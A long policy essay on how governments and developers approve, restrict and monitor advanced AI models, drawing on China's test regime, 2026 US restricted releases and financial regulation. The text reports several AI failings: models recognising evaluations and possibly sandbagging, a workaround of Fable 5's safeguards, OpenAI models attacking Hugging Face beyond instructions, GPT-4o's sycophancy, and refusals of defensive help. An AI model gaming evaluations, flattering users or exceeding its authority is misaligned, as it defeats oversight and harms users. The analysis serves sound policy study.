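China has required something close to approval since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A company must complete a security assessment and a filing if it offers the public a service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chat assistants. The company sends its documents and test results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. The company can't lawfully launch the service until the filing is complete.

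The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company that only develops a model, or uses it internally, doesn't have to file. An app that only calls a model that has already been through the process can usually register locally, which is simpler.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, according to the CAC, and another 105 apps or features had registered locally. By the end of March 2025, the number of completed filings had risen to 346. The CAC lists only the services that succeed, not applications that fail or are abandoned, so the totals don't show how strict it is.

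The tests come from a technical document called TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over from it in November 2025 and kept the same basic method. The document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, harm to the country's image, terrorism or pornography (eight risks)
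- discrimination (nine)
- commercial violations, such as breaches of copyright or trade secrets (five)
- violations of other people's rights, including harm to their physical or mental health (seven)
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical information and psychological counselling (two)

The company writes banks of test questions that cover these risks. TC260-003 then sets minimum samples and pass marks:

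| What the test checks | Questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable, across all 31 risks | At least 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers what it should | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at most 5% |

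American and European rules mostly lack pass marks like these. The marks are fairly lenient, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The smaller samples also leave some room for luck. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% on 300 questions, so a company that quietly repeated the test with new samples could expect to pass before long.

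The last row of the table is unusual and useful because it penalises a model for refusing too much. Without it, a developer could pass by making its assistant refuse anything difficult. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so it can't refuse all political questions. A similar test for health questions would protect people who have nobody else to ask at night.

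A developer has to satisfy more than the published standard. In *China deploys censors to create 'socialist' AI* (2024), McMorrow and Hu of the Financial Times reported that, in addition to the company's own tests, officials put their own questions to the models, many of them about politics. An employee of one company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

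Chinese law includes a limited form of target market, since Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires providers to state which users, occasions and purposes their service suits. But most of the tests are the same whoever those users are. For example, a model's answer about a banned political movement gets the same mark whether the service is for historians or schoolchildren.

### What a test of the model leaves out

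Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both countries' approaches start from a mistaken premise. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. For example, the text of a fraudulent email may be an ordinary request to open an attachment, and the harm lies in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write such emails would also refuse many honest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, for instance in email filters.

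Narayanan and Kapoor are right about emails, but their argument is weaker when a model can do most of a crime itself. If a model can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and break in, knowing its user's purpose would still help, but the ability alone gives the hospital a reason to fix its software quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for adversarial testing as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. A government could use 30 days of access this way, to repair important software before thousands of people have the model, without having to declare the model safe or unsafe.

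Downloadable weights are also a problem for their view, because there may be no email provider or deployer who can stop the harm. Testing the model is then one of the few things an approver can still do before release.

A more practical weakness is that a hacking test doesn't measure how a model responds to a lonely teenager or the mother asking about paracetamol. Two models could get identical scores on the classified benchmark even if one were far more likely to encourage a suicidal user. *Certified Safe* describes a case from 1937 in which an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, before shipping it around the country. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

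Medical device law and the EU's high-risk rules don't work well for general assistants, because both depend heavily on intended purpose, which developers can partly control. This weakens the argument that the American review is only meant to deal with hacking and can leave medicines and children to other laws. Regulators could instead add tests, as China's standard does by including physical and mental health among its 31 risks. Tests for vulnerable users would have to include long conversations, and somebody would have to decide how many bad answers are too many. The minimum of twenty questions that TC260-003 requires for a health risk is far too low.

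Officials should be careful with the word "approved", because a user who hears that the government has approved an assistant may reasonably think that somebody checked its advice on medicines.

### Secret rules, large companies and political favours

If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models on them and criminals might learn from them. This justifies hiding the test questions, but not hiding which models the rules cover, how a developer can challenge a decision or what follows from a high score. Outsiders can't object to a standard they haven't seen. Australia's regulator could object to bad target markets because issuers had to publish them.

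Secrecy also favours companies that already talk to the government, because a new developer would struggle to design a model or plan its release around a framework it cannot read. Even with public rules, a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and security staff over far more customers. Several of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper warned that a licence could stifle innovation and did not commit all of its authors to every claim.

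High thresholds partly address this worry. *Certified Safe* argues that few models would need review, because reaching dangerous abilities takes a very large investment, and the July FRONTIER Act reserved its heaviest duties for companies with billions in revenue. But Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that better data and new methods can produce a leading model with less computing power. A small company might then have a model as dangerous as a large company's, but no verifier. An approver who cares about danger has to test that model too, and paying for the test with public money is probably the fairest way to limit the burden.

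A government could abuse approval to help its political allies. The Center for American Progress describes a scenario in which officials name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and exclude the Democrats. It also fears that officials could set secret conditions for release that dictate what a model may say. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI" and is fighting Anthropic in court over its separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk.

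Control over political speech is one of the stated aims of China's system, and it is largely up to the government whether an answer harms the country's image. In a hacking test, officials can argue about how many attempts to allow, but whether the model broke into the test network is a matter of fact. A review limited to measurable abilities therefore gives officials less room for abuse, provided they keep to that limit.

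Law can further limit officials' discretion. The July FRONTIER Act would have required each emergency order to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the order would have expired unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could have demanded a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and then gone to court. No federal official could have restricted a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except under the act, so the government could not have avoided these safeguards by using export controls on the same grounds. Judges might still have deferred to officials when the evidence was classified, but the developer could at least have challenged the order, and Congress would have received a copy of every order.

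### When the model notices the test

All of these systems assume that a model will behave the same way after the test as it did during it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives reason to doubt this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

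If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests it suspects reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Normally, 10,000 tests without a failure would support an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000. But if the model suspected nothing in only 4% of those tests, just 400 of the results are useful, and the bound rises to 3 in 400, which is 25 times higher.

That calculation is pessimistic. A model may identify a task as a possible test without being certain, and even a model that is certain may behave no differently. It also matters how often this happens during real work. If the model also identifies 96% of real tasks as possible tests, it isn't distinguishing tests from real work, and the test results may be quite representative.

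In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's are probably better at this.

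Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by building it from real work, including untidy files and half-finished instructions. They can also vary how artificial a test looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Neither method proves that the model mistook the test for real use, and a break-in at a hospital is difficult to stage realistically.

Hacking benchmarks are less exposed to this problem than tests of good behaviour, because a model that detects the test still gets a valid score if it performs as well as it can. But a model could deliberately do badly to avoid designation. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied a simple version of this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Further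 training on a handful of good examples was often enough.

This is encouraging for a government that has 30 days with a model, as long as the developer lets it do the extra training. But the researchers planted the hidden abilities themselves and had good examples to train on. For hacking skills beyond those of any human expert, there may be no one who can supply such examples.

A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into the test network can break into networks, whether or not it identified the situation as a test. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have allowed too few attempts, or the model may have held back. An approver can defend restricting a model that succeeds at such a task much more easily than clearing one that fails.

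## Deciding who may use a model

AI developers have begun to check who users are before letting them use a model's hacking abilities, because they can't list every reason someone might have for searching a program for flaws. Brokers similarly test clients before letting them trade options, since they can't predict every trade a client will make.

An access check resembles a broker's suitability check, but the broker's check mainly protects the client, who usually has little to gain by lying. An access check mainly protects other people, such as the patients of a hospital that a thief wants to attack, and the thief will lie. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for checking users anyway, because the same skill can be used to repair a flaw or exploit it, and the risk therefore depends on the user as well as the model.

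### Three restricted releases in 2026

In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar one.

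On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements. By 2 June, the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

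Choosing partners by the size of the possible damage makes sense for a head start, because repairing a widely used program protects everybody who runs it, but it doesn't help a small clinic that wrote its own booking software. The head start would also be short, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Fortune (2026) also relayed a report that outsiders had gained access to the restricted model within weeks, partly through a contractor.

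Anthropic released two versions of a successor on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department's export controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version.

Access now depended on nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Nationality was also a strange test for this danger, because it would have admitted an American thief and excluded a security engineer at a German hospital.

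The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government could check the claim by running those models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, and complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

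On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

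While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to start GPT-5.6 with a short list of customers. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from asking permission to sending a copy of the list.

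Quartz (2026) reports that there were roughly 20 partners. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 under export controls | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the users | Anthropic | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, with the government approving each customer by Altman's account |
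| Stated criterion | Critical software | US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure | None published |
| Number admitted | About 50, then about 150 more | More than 100 | About 20 |
| Start of restricted access | April | 26 June | 26 June |
| How wider access came | A successor with heavy safeguards, Fable 5, in June | The department lifted the controls on 30 June, though Mythos 5 stayed with selected organisations | The government agreed to a general release on 9 July |

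OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers and the people defending computer systems. Altman was more relaxed once the model was out, saying that the government's testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Thirteen days is fairly quick, but it is hard to judge whether the process was fair without knowing how the 20 partners were chosen. Altman also didn't say what the "many changes" were, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the model any safer.

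In September OpenAI tried a better arrangement for its next model, Astra, by restricting an ability instead of the whole model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that at first only a small group of unnamed testers, who protect critical infrastructure, would get Astra's full hacking abilities. Everyone else would get a version that refused most hacking requests. An office worker could then use Astra for her emails without waiting for anyone to decide who should have those abilities.

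### Verified access for security researchers

Hand-picked lists can't cover all the people who test software for a living, so both companies also take applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Main evidence | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Photo ID for individuals; registration details for organisations; a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
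| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Proof of professional security work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test those systems, and a list of tasks that the Red Team tier blocks | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals can apply only for the first tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the third tier. Extortion, mass destruction of data and some other activities remain banned in every tier.

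This is a much better check than the questionnaires that some Australian fund issuers used, where "yes" was always the right answer. Anthropic asks for evidence it can look up in a public registry and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But some requirements rest on the applicant's word. Organisations attest that they have the required security controls, and in-house teams confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. The checks are therefore fairly good evidence of who the applicant is and what she does for a living, but much weaker evidence of what she will do with the model.

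OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. To get Blue, the lower tier, an individual must be an adult with a paid account, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone does not give access. Only organisations can apply for Red.

The two tiers give users very different things. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login system:

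| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes an outer layer of screening that sometimes blocks ordinary defensive work, but the model itself still refuses nearly all of the most dangerous requests. A thief who got through the easier check would therefore gain little help with those requests. It makes sense to put more effort into the stricter check because it protects almost everything that matters.

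The companies doing the checking also earn money from the people they approve. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue. Hong Kong's banks had a similar conflict of interest when they judged whether minibonds suited their customers. Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase doesn't guarantee access, and an attack by an approved customer would badly embarrass the company. An outside body could still test the companies' checks by submitting false applications. If a company rejected all of 300 well-forged applications, we could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that forgeries of that quality succeed less than 1% of the time. This test would be cheap and would show how well the company's checks work in practice.

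### Children

Age is the clearest basis for excluding someone from a general assistant, though a user's age is hard to determine. A user is either under 18 or not, whatever she is asking about, and her status changes on a known date.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The software uses signs such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the user is active to estimate whether the user is a child. A user who seems to be under 18 gets a stricter version, with less access to content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. Adults who are mistaken for minors can verify their age, for example with a selfie.

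Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further by barring under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, after families had sued it over teenagers' suicides and other harm. Teenagers could still use its characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots". The definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. It depends on what the system can do, so advertising a general assistant for office work isn't enough to exempt it. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind children to take a break and tell them that they are talking to a machine. They must also take measures to avoid showing children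 sexually explicit images.

The duties towards children apply when the operator *knows* that the user is a minor, so a company that avoids finding out its users' ages may owe them less than one that checks. The Australian duty has the same weakness, and American Express escaped it because nobody at the company had drawn the conclusion from its figures.

Age checks mistake some children for adults and some adults for children. Estimates from a face are often wrong by a few years, so they are least useful for telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are children, and its software misses 10% of the children and mistakes 5% of the adults for children (these rates are invented). Ten children get the adult version and 45 adults get the children's version. The developer can set the software to flag more users as possible children, but this will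 annoy more adults, and more of them will have to provide a selfie or an identity document.

Children also get around checks. On other services they have given false birth dates, borrowed a parent's account or face, and used software that makes them appear to be in another country. A check will stop some children and delay others, but a developer shouldn't assume that its adult version has no child users.

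The best response to a doubtful age check depends on what the user loses. Under OpenAI's approach, a misjudged adult still has an assistant, and a child can still get help with fractions. A ban like Character.AI's takes more away from the user and gives a teenager a stronger reason to cheat or move to a service that doesn't check. A ban may still be right for a product built around emotional attachment, where a milder version might leave most of the danger in place. For a general assistant, giving the user a stricter version seems the better default.

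### When another company supplies the model

An AI deployer often knows who the users are, much as a distributor in finance knows the customer. Suppose a company builds a homework helper on a general model and sells it to a school for a class of 12-year-olds. The company knows who the product is for, but the model's developer may see only questions about fractions. It therefore makes sense for the deployer to check ages and tell the developer that the users are children.

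Anthropic controls how much of a model's hacking ability a deployer may pass on to its customers. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background for one defined task. A hospital that buys such a product might receive a list of suggested repairs, but its staff can't ask the model to write an attack. The deployer has in effect turned a general model into a product with a stated use, and a tester can check whether the product provides anything beyond that use.

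A security firm in Anthropic's verification programme needs separate approval for each service it offers to customers. The firm's own staff may use the model and give customers finished work they have reviewed, or the firm may sell a product whose users can't direct the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

OpenAI likewise forbids ordinary Daybreak members from passing on their access. Under a separate arrangement, companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike can build the models into security products and client services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

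Deciding who may use a model can be harder when it is offered through a cloud company. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that both tiers were available on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses rent models from several developers. OpenAI had warned in April that it might have less information about the user, the setting and the purpose of a request on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's programme normally requires human review of automated safety warnings, which Bedrock does not yet support, so most Bedrock customers can't join.

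Each company may have only part of the information needed to spot misuse. A security firm knows whether a hospital agreed to a test, but the developer is better placed to notice that customers of three different firms are all probing the same hospital. EU distributors must tell a financial product's manufacturer about sales into the negative target market, and a similar duty would be useful for companies that deploy AI models. A deployer could report which types of customer it serves, how many requests it blocked and any use outside the approved service, without naming every client.

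### Weights that anyone can download

Controls on who may use a model do not work when its weights are public, because nobody screens the people who download them. The developer has to build any restriction into the model before release.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to reduce its hacking ability, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, though its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

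The model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which might frustrate a thief with little skill or patience. But the public still received a model that passed about four fifths of the test. General programming ability probably accounts for much of the remaining score, since someone who understands software well can work out how to break it. Removing that ability would also ruin the model for honest programmers.

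The restriction may not last either, because someone with the weights can train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. An approver should therefore test open weights both as the developer supplies them and after some hostile retraining. If the retrained model is too dangerous to release to everyone, the only effective way left to control access is to keep the weights private.

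### The costs of checking users

A check that keeps out criminals also rejects some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a hacking model and 20 of them are criminals. If the check rejects 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else (again, invented rates), it keeps out 18 criminals and 499 honest applicants, and lets in two criminals. That may be justified if each criminal could shut down a hospital, but about 97% of the people it rejects have done nothing wrong.

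Rejected applicants may get little explanation. OpenAI tells them that its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and it excludes everyone under 18, even skilled researchers. OpenAI also removed some Blue users' access because of a fault in its own verification process, then asked them to reapply without promising to readmit them.

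When OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model, Forlini reports. For a company under attack, waiting two days for a decision can be as bad as being refused, so verified access helps mainly those who applied before they needed it. Developers could reduce this problem by offering known victims fast, temporary access, with a person watching the session.

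These programmes also reduce members' privacy. Individuals hand over identity documents and sometimes a live selfie to join, and Anthropic normally keeps data on what members do. A security researcher's requests may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet, so those records would be valuable to a thief. The export controls created a need for still more information, and the law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer also reports that the legal technology company Legion sued the government after its Canadian teams lost access.

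Whoever decides which companies may use a model can favour friends. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved Mythos 5 users "at any time". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which companies were on the list. A security firm left off it could lose clients to a listed rival, and would have no published standard to use in challenging its exclusion. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) had already asked the Commerce Department who would decide whether access could return. There is no evidence that politics determined these lists, but such evidence would be hard to find because of the secrecy.

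Developers can also favour some applicants over others. Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, were among the first to get Mythos Preview. They also run a large part of the world's computing infrastructure, so a neutral committee would probably have picked them too. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help outsiders tell whether a developer chose applicants on merit or out of favouritism. Anthropic publishes fairly detailed criteria for its verification programme and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it judges the second application itself.

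Finally, a verified user can still misuse the model. She may take a bribe, quarrel with her employer or lose control of her account. The model may also go beyond her instructions, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face, and no check on the user would prevent that. Limits on the number of users and physical security keys reduce some of these risks. But a tester who attacks a company without permission may type much the same requests as one with a signed contract. Verification does at least give the developer the user's name, her employer and usually a record of her requests, which investigators could use as a starting point.

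## Monitoring, withdrawal and liability after release

A firm that described its market badly before release can still learn who uses its product and what happens to them, then change or withdraw it. Financial regulators took a similar approach to contracts for difference (CFDs), for which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) thought there might be no suitable target market.

### Contracts for difference

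A CFD lets a client bet on the price of something, such as a share, without owning it. She puts down a deposit, called margin, and gains or loses as if she had bought a much larger position. Leverage is the ratio of that position to her deposit. At 10:1, a €1,000 deposit gives her a €10,000 position, and a 5% fall in the share price costs her €500.

Regulators could measure the results because brokers' accounts record every loss. ESMA (2018) reported that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money, with average losses of between €1,600 and €29,000 per client. From August 2018 it restricted the product across the EU:

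- It capped leverage at between 30:1 and 2:1, with lower caps for things whose prices move more. Mondaq's *ESMA Agrees To Prohibit Binary Options And Restrict CFDs* lists 30:1 for major currency pairs, 20:1 for gold and major share indices, 5:1 for individual shares and 2:1 for cryptocurrencies.
- Brokers had to start closing a client's positions once her account fell to half of the required margin.
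- A client could not lose more than the money in her account.
- Brokers could not offer bonuses for trading.
- Each broker had to display a warning with the percentage of its own retail accounts that lost money.

With a cap of 5:1, the client's €1,000 gives her a €5,000 position in a share. If the share falls by 10%, she has lost €500 and the broker closes the position. If it falls by 30% overnight, before the broker can act, she loses her €1,000 but does not owe the remaining €500.

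ESMA looked at what was happening to CFD clients and limited the features that harmed them most, without needing a better description of those clients.

*The leverage substitution* (Pelster, 2022), the best study of the caps' effects, compared clients of one international trading platform who were subject to the caps with clients who were not. Under the caps, the average return on a trade rose by about 1.24 percentage points, and losses of more than 60% became much rarer. Clients also moved to riskier bets, choosing shares that were about 7% more volatile and trading cryptocurrencies more often.

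This substitution cancelled only a small part of the benefit. A position's risk is roughly the share's volatility multiplied by the leverage. If a client's leverage falls from 10 to 5 and she picks shares that are 7% more volatile, her risk falls to about 54% of what it was. But the clients who had used the most leverage did not earn significantly better returns afterwards, and they were presumably among the people ESMA most wanted to protect.

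Pelster could not follow clients who left for another broker. LeapRate's *ESMA warns providers selling CFDs to retail clients* reports that some EU firms were offering to move clients' accounts to sister companies outside the EU. When ESMA (2018) renewed the measures, it noted that more clients were asking to count as professionals, who were exempt. Euromoney's *Europe’s retail FX CFD ban ‘ineffective’ before being scrapped* found little evidence that the measures had done more than push business offshore. That conclusion goes too far, given Pelster's results for the clients who stayed. The measures lapsed in July 2019 because most national regulators had adopted permanent rules at least as strict, according to ESMA (2019).

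Others may have moved to turbos, which are similar leveraged products that expire worthless, or nearly so, if the price touches a set level. *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2025) reports that the number of German retail clients trading turbos rose by about 110% between 2019 and 2023. Over those five years, 74.2% of them lost money, more than €3.4 billion in total. The average turbo had leverage of 46 when issued, far above the CFD caps. The caps don't account for all of this growth, because retail trading of every kind boomed in the same period.

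The turbo figures also show that a warning can have little effect. Brokers must assess whether clients understand such a product, but may let those who fail the assessment trade it after a warning. At at least two of the brokers surveyed, about 90% of the clients who failed traded turbos anyway.

Australia introduced similar limits on CFDs in March 2021. *ASIC Proposes 10-Year Extension of CFD Product Intervention Order to 2037* (Hobart, 2026) reports that retail clients' net losses fell from A$372 million to A$33 million a quarter in the first six months. Active accounts fell by only 29%, so the average loss per account fell by about 87%. These figures only compare results before and after the change, so calmer markets may explain part of the fall.

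ASIC (2026) found that 68% of retail CFD investors still lost money in the 2024 financial year, more than A$458 million in all. It also found that over half of the sector had broken the order by offering "margin discounts", which in effect let clients bet more than the caps allowed. ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) reports that its review of the sector recovered more than A$39 million for clients. The caps reduced clients' losses, but they did not make CFDs a good product for the public, and somebody had to keep checking that brokers obeyed them.

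### Stop orders

ASIC can act faster with stop orders. An interim order lasts 21 days unless ASIC revokes it earlier. By mid-2026, ASIC had issued 97 interim orders and only two final ones under the design and distribution rules (ASIC, 2026). Most firms evidently prefer to correct the target market determination or withdraw the product.

One of the latest cases involved two property funds run by Stratfund. One fund had a four-year minimum term, but its target market determination included people who needed to withdraw money every year. The determination also suggested they could put up to 75% of their investable assets into the fund. Stratfund cut this to 25% and corrected the withdrawal terms, and ASIC revoked its orders on 20 July.

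Stratfund changed its description of the buyers, whereas the CFD brokers had to change the product. A new description of the users would achieve much less for a general-purpose model, because people would keep asking the same questions in the same app. A stop order also does nothing for people who have already bought, so an investor locked into a fund for four years stays locked in. An AI developer, by contrast, can replace the model for every user of its own app within a day.

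The developer of a general-purpose model is much worse placed to notice harm than a broker, who knows how much each client has lost. If an assistant tells a mother the wrong dose of paracetamol, she may close the app satisfied, and the developer's records will contain a short conversation and perhaps a thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, its main model at the time, in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied.

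OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this version passed the company's checks:

| Check before release | What happened |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability, behaviour and usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly concerned malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health; none measured sycophancy |
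| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |

OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against the good results from the trial and released the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in it.

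OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching early use and feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. On Sunday night the company responded by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

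This was extremely fast by the standards of finance, where American Express took months to act on its cancellation figures. But OpenAI was also lucky, because the flattery was so crude that people found it funny and posted examples. If the model had instead been slightly too agreeable about stopping medication, very few people might have complained.

### What a review trigger would have needed to measure

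A trigger based on satisfaction would have failed, because flattery raises satisfaction. A useful trigger has to measure something that users don't reward.

Testers could check a model for sycophancy by collecting 1,000 arguments between two people, such as a couple's quarrel about money. In separate conversations, they would give the model each person's side and ask who is right. A sycophantic model will often side with each person in turn. Because those answers contradict each other, the testers don't need to know who is right.

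Suppose the previous version backed both people in 10% of the arguments, and the developer has set a limit of 12% (these numbers are invented). If the new version scores 15%, the developer has to hold it back. With only 100 arguments, a model whose true rate was 12% would score 15% or more by chance in about one test in five. With 1,000 arguments, this would happen in only a few tests in a thousand.

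After release, the developer could keep a random 5% of users on the old version for a few weeks and compare how often each version encourages people to stop a treatment, leave a job or cut off a relative. Because both groups would use the app on the same days, a busy weekend or a tax deadline would not distort the comparison. A named person would have to restore the old version if the difference passed a set limit.

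These measures are easy to design now that the flattery is known. OpenAI had discussed the risk before the release but had no launch test for it, and the next problem may be one that nobody has discussed. The expert testers did notice something, so if, say, two of them object, the developer could also delay the release until somebody has investigated. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on this kind of evidence even when the figures look good.

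### When is an updated model a new product?

OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

If every update needed fresh approval, though, the delays would add up. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A 30-day review of each, like the one the US government can now carry out before a model's release, would have taken 150 days in total. The repair was also an update, so under a strict rule OpenAI would have needed permission to change the instructions on Sunday night, while people went on using the faulty version.

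Computing power is a poor way to decide which updates matter. An update like this one would probably fall far below the EU's one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a developer's own later training as part of the same model's life. But the Code of Practice requires a developer to update its risk assessment when it has reason to think the assessment no longer holds. California requires a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model.

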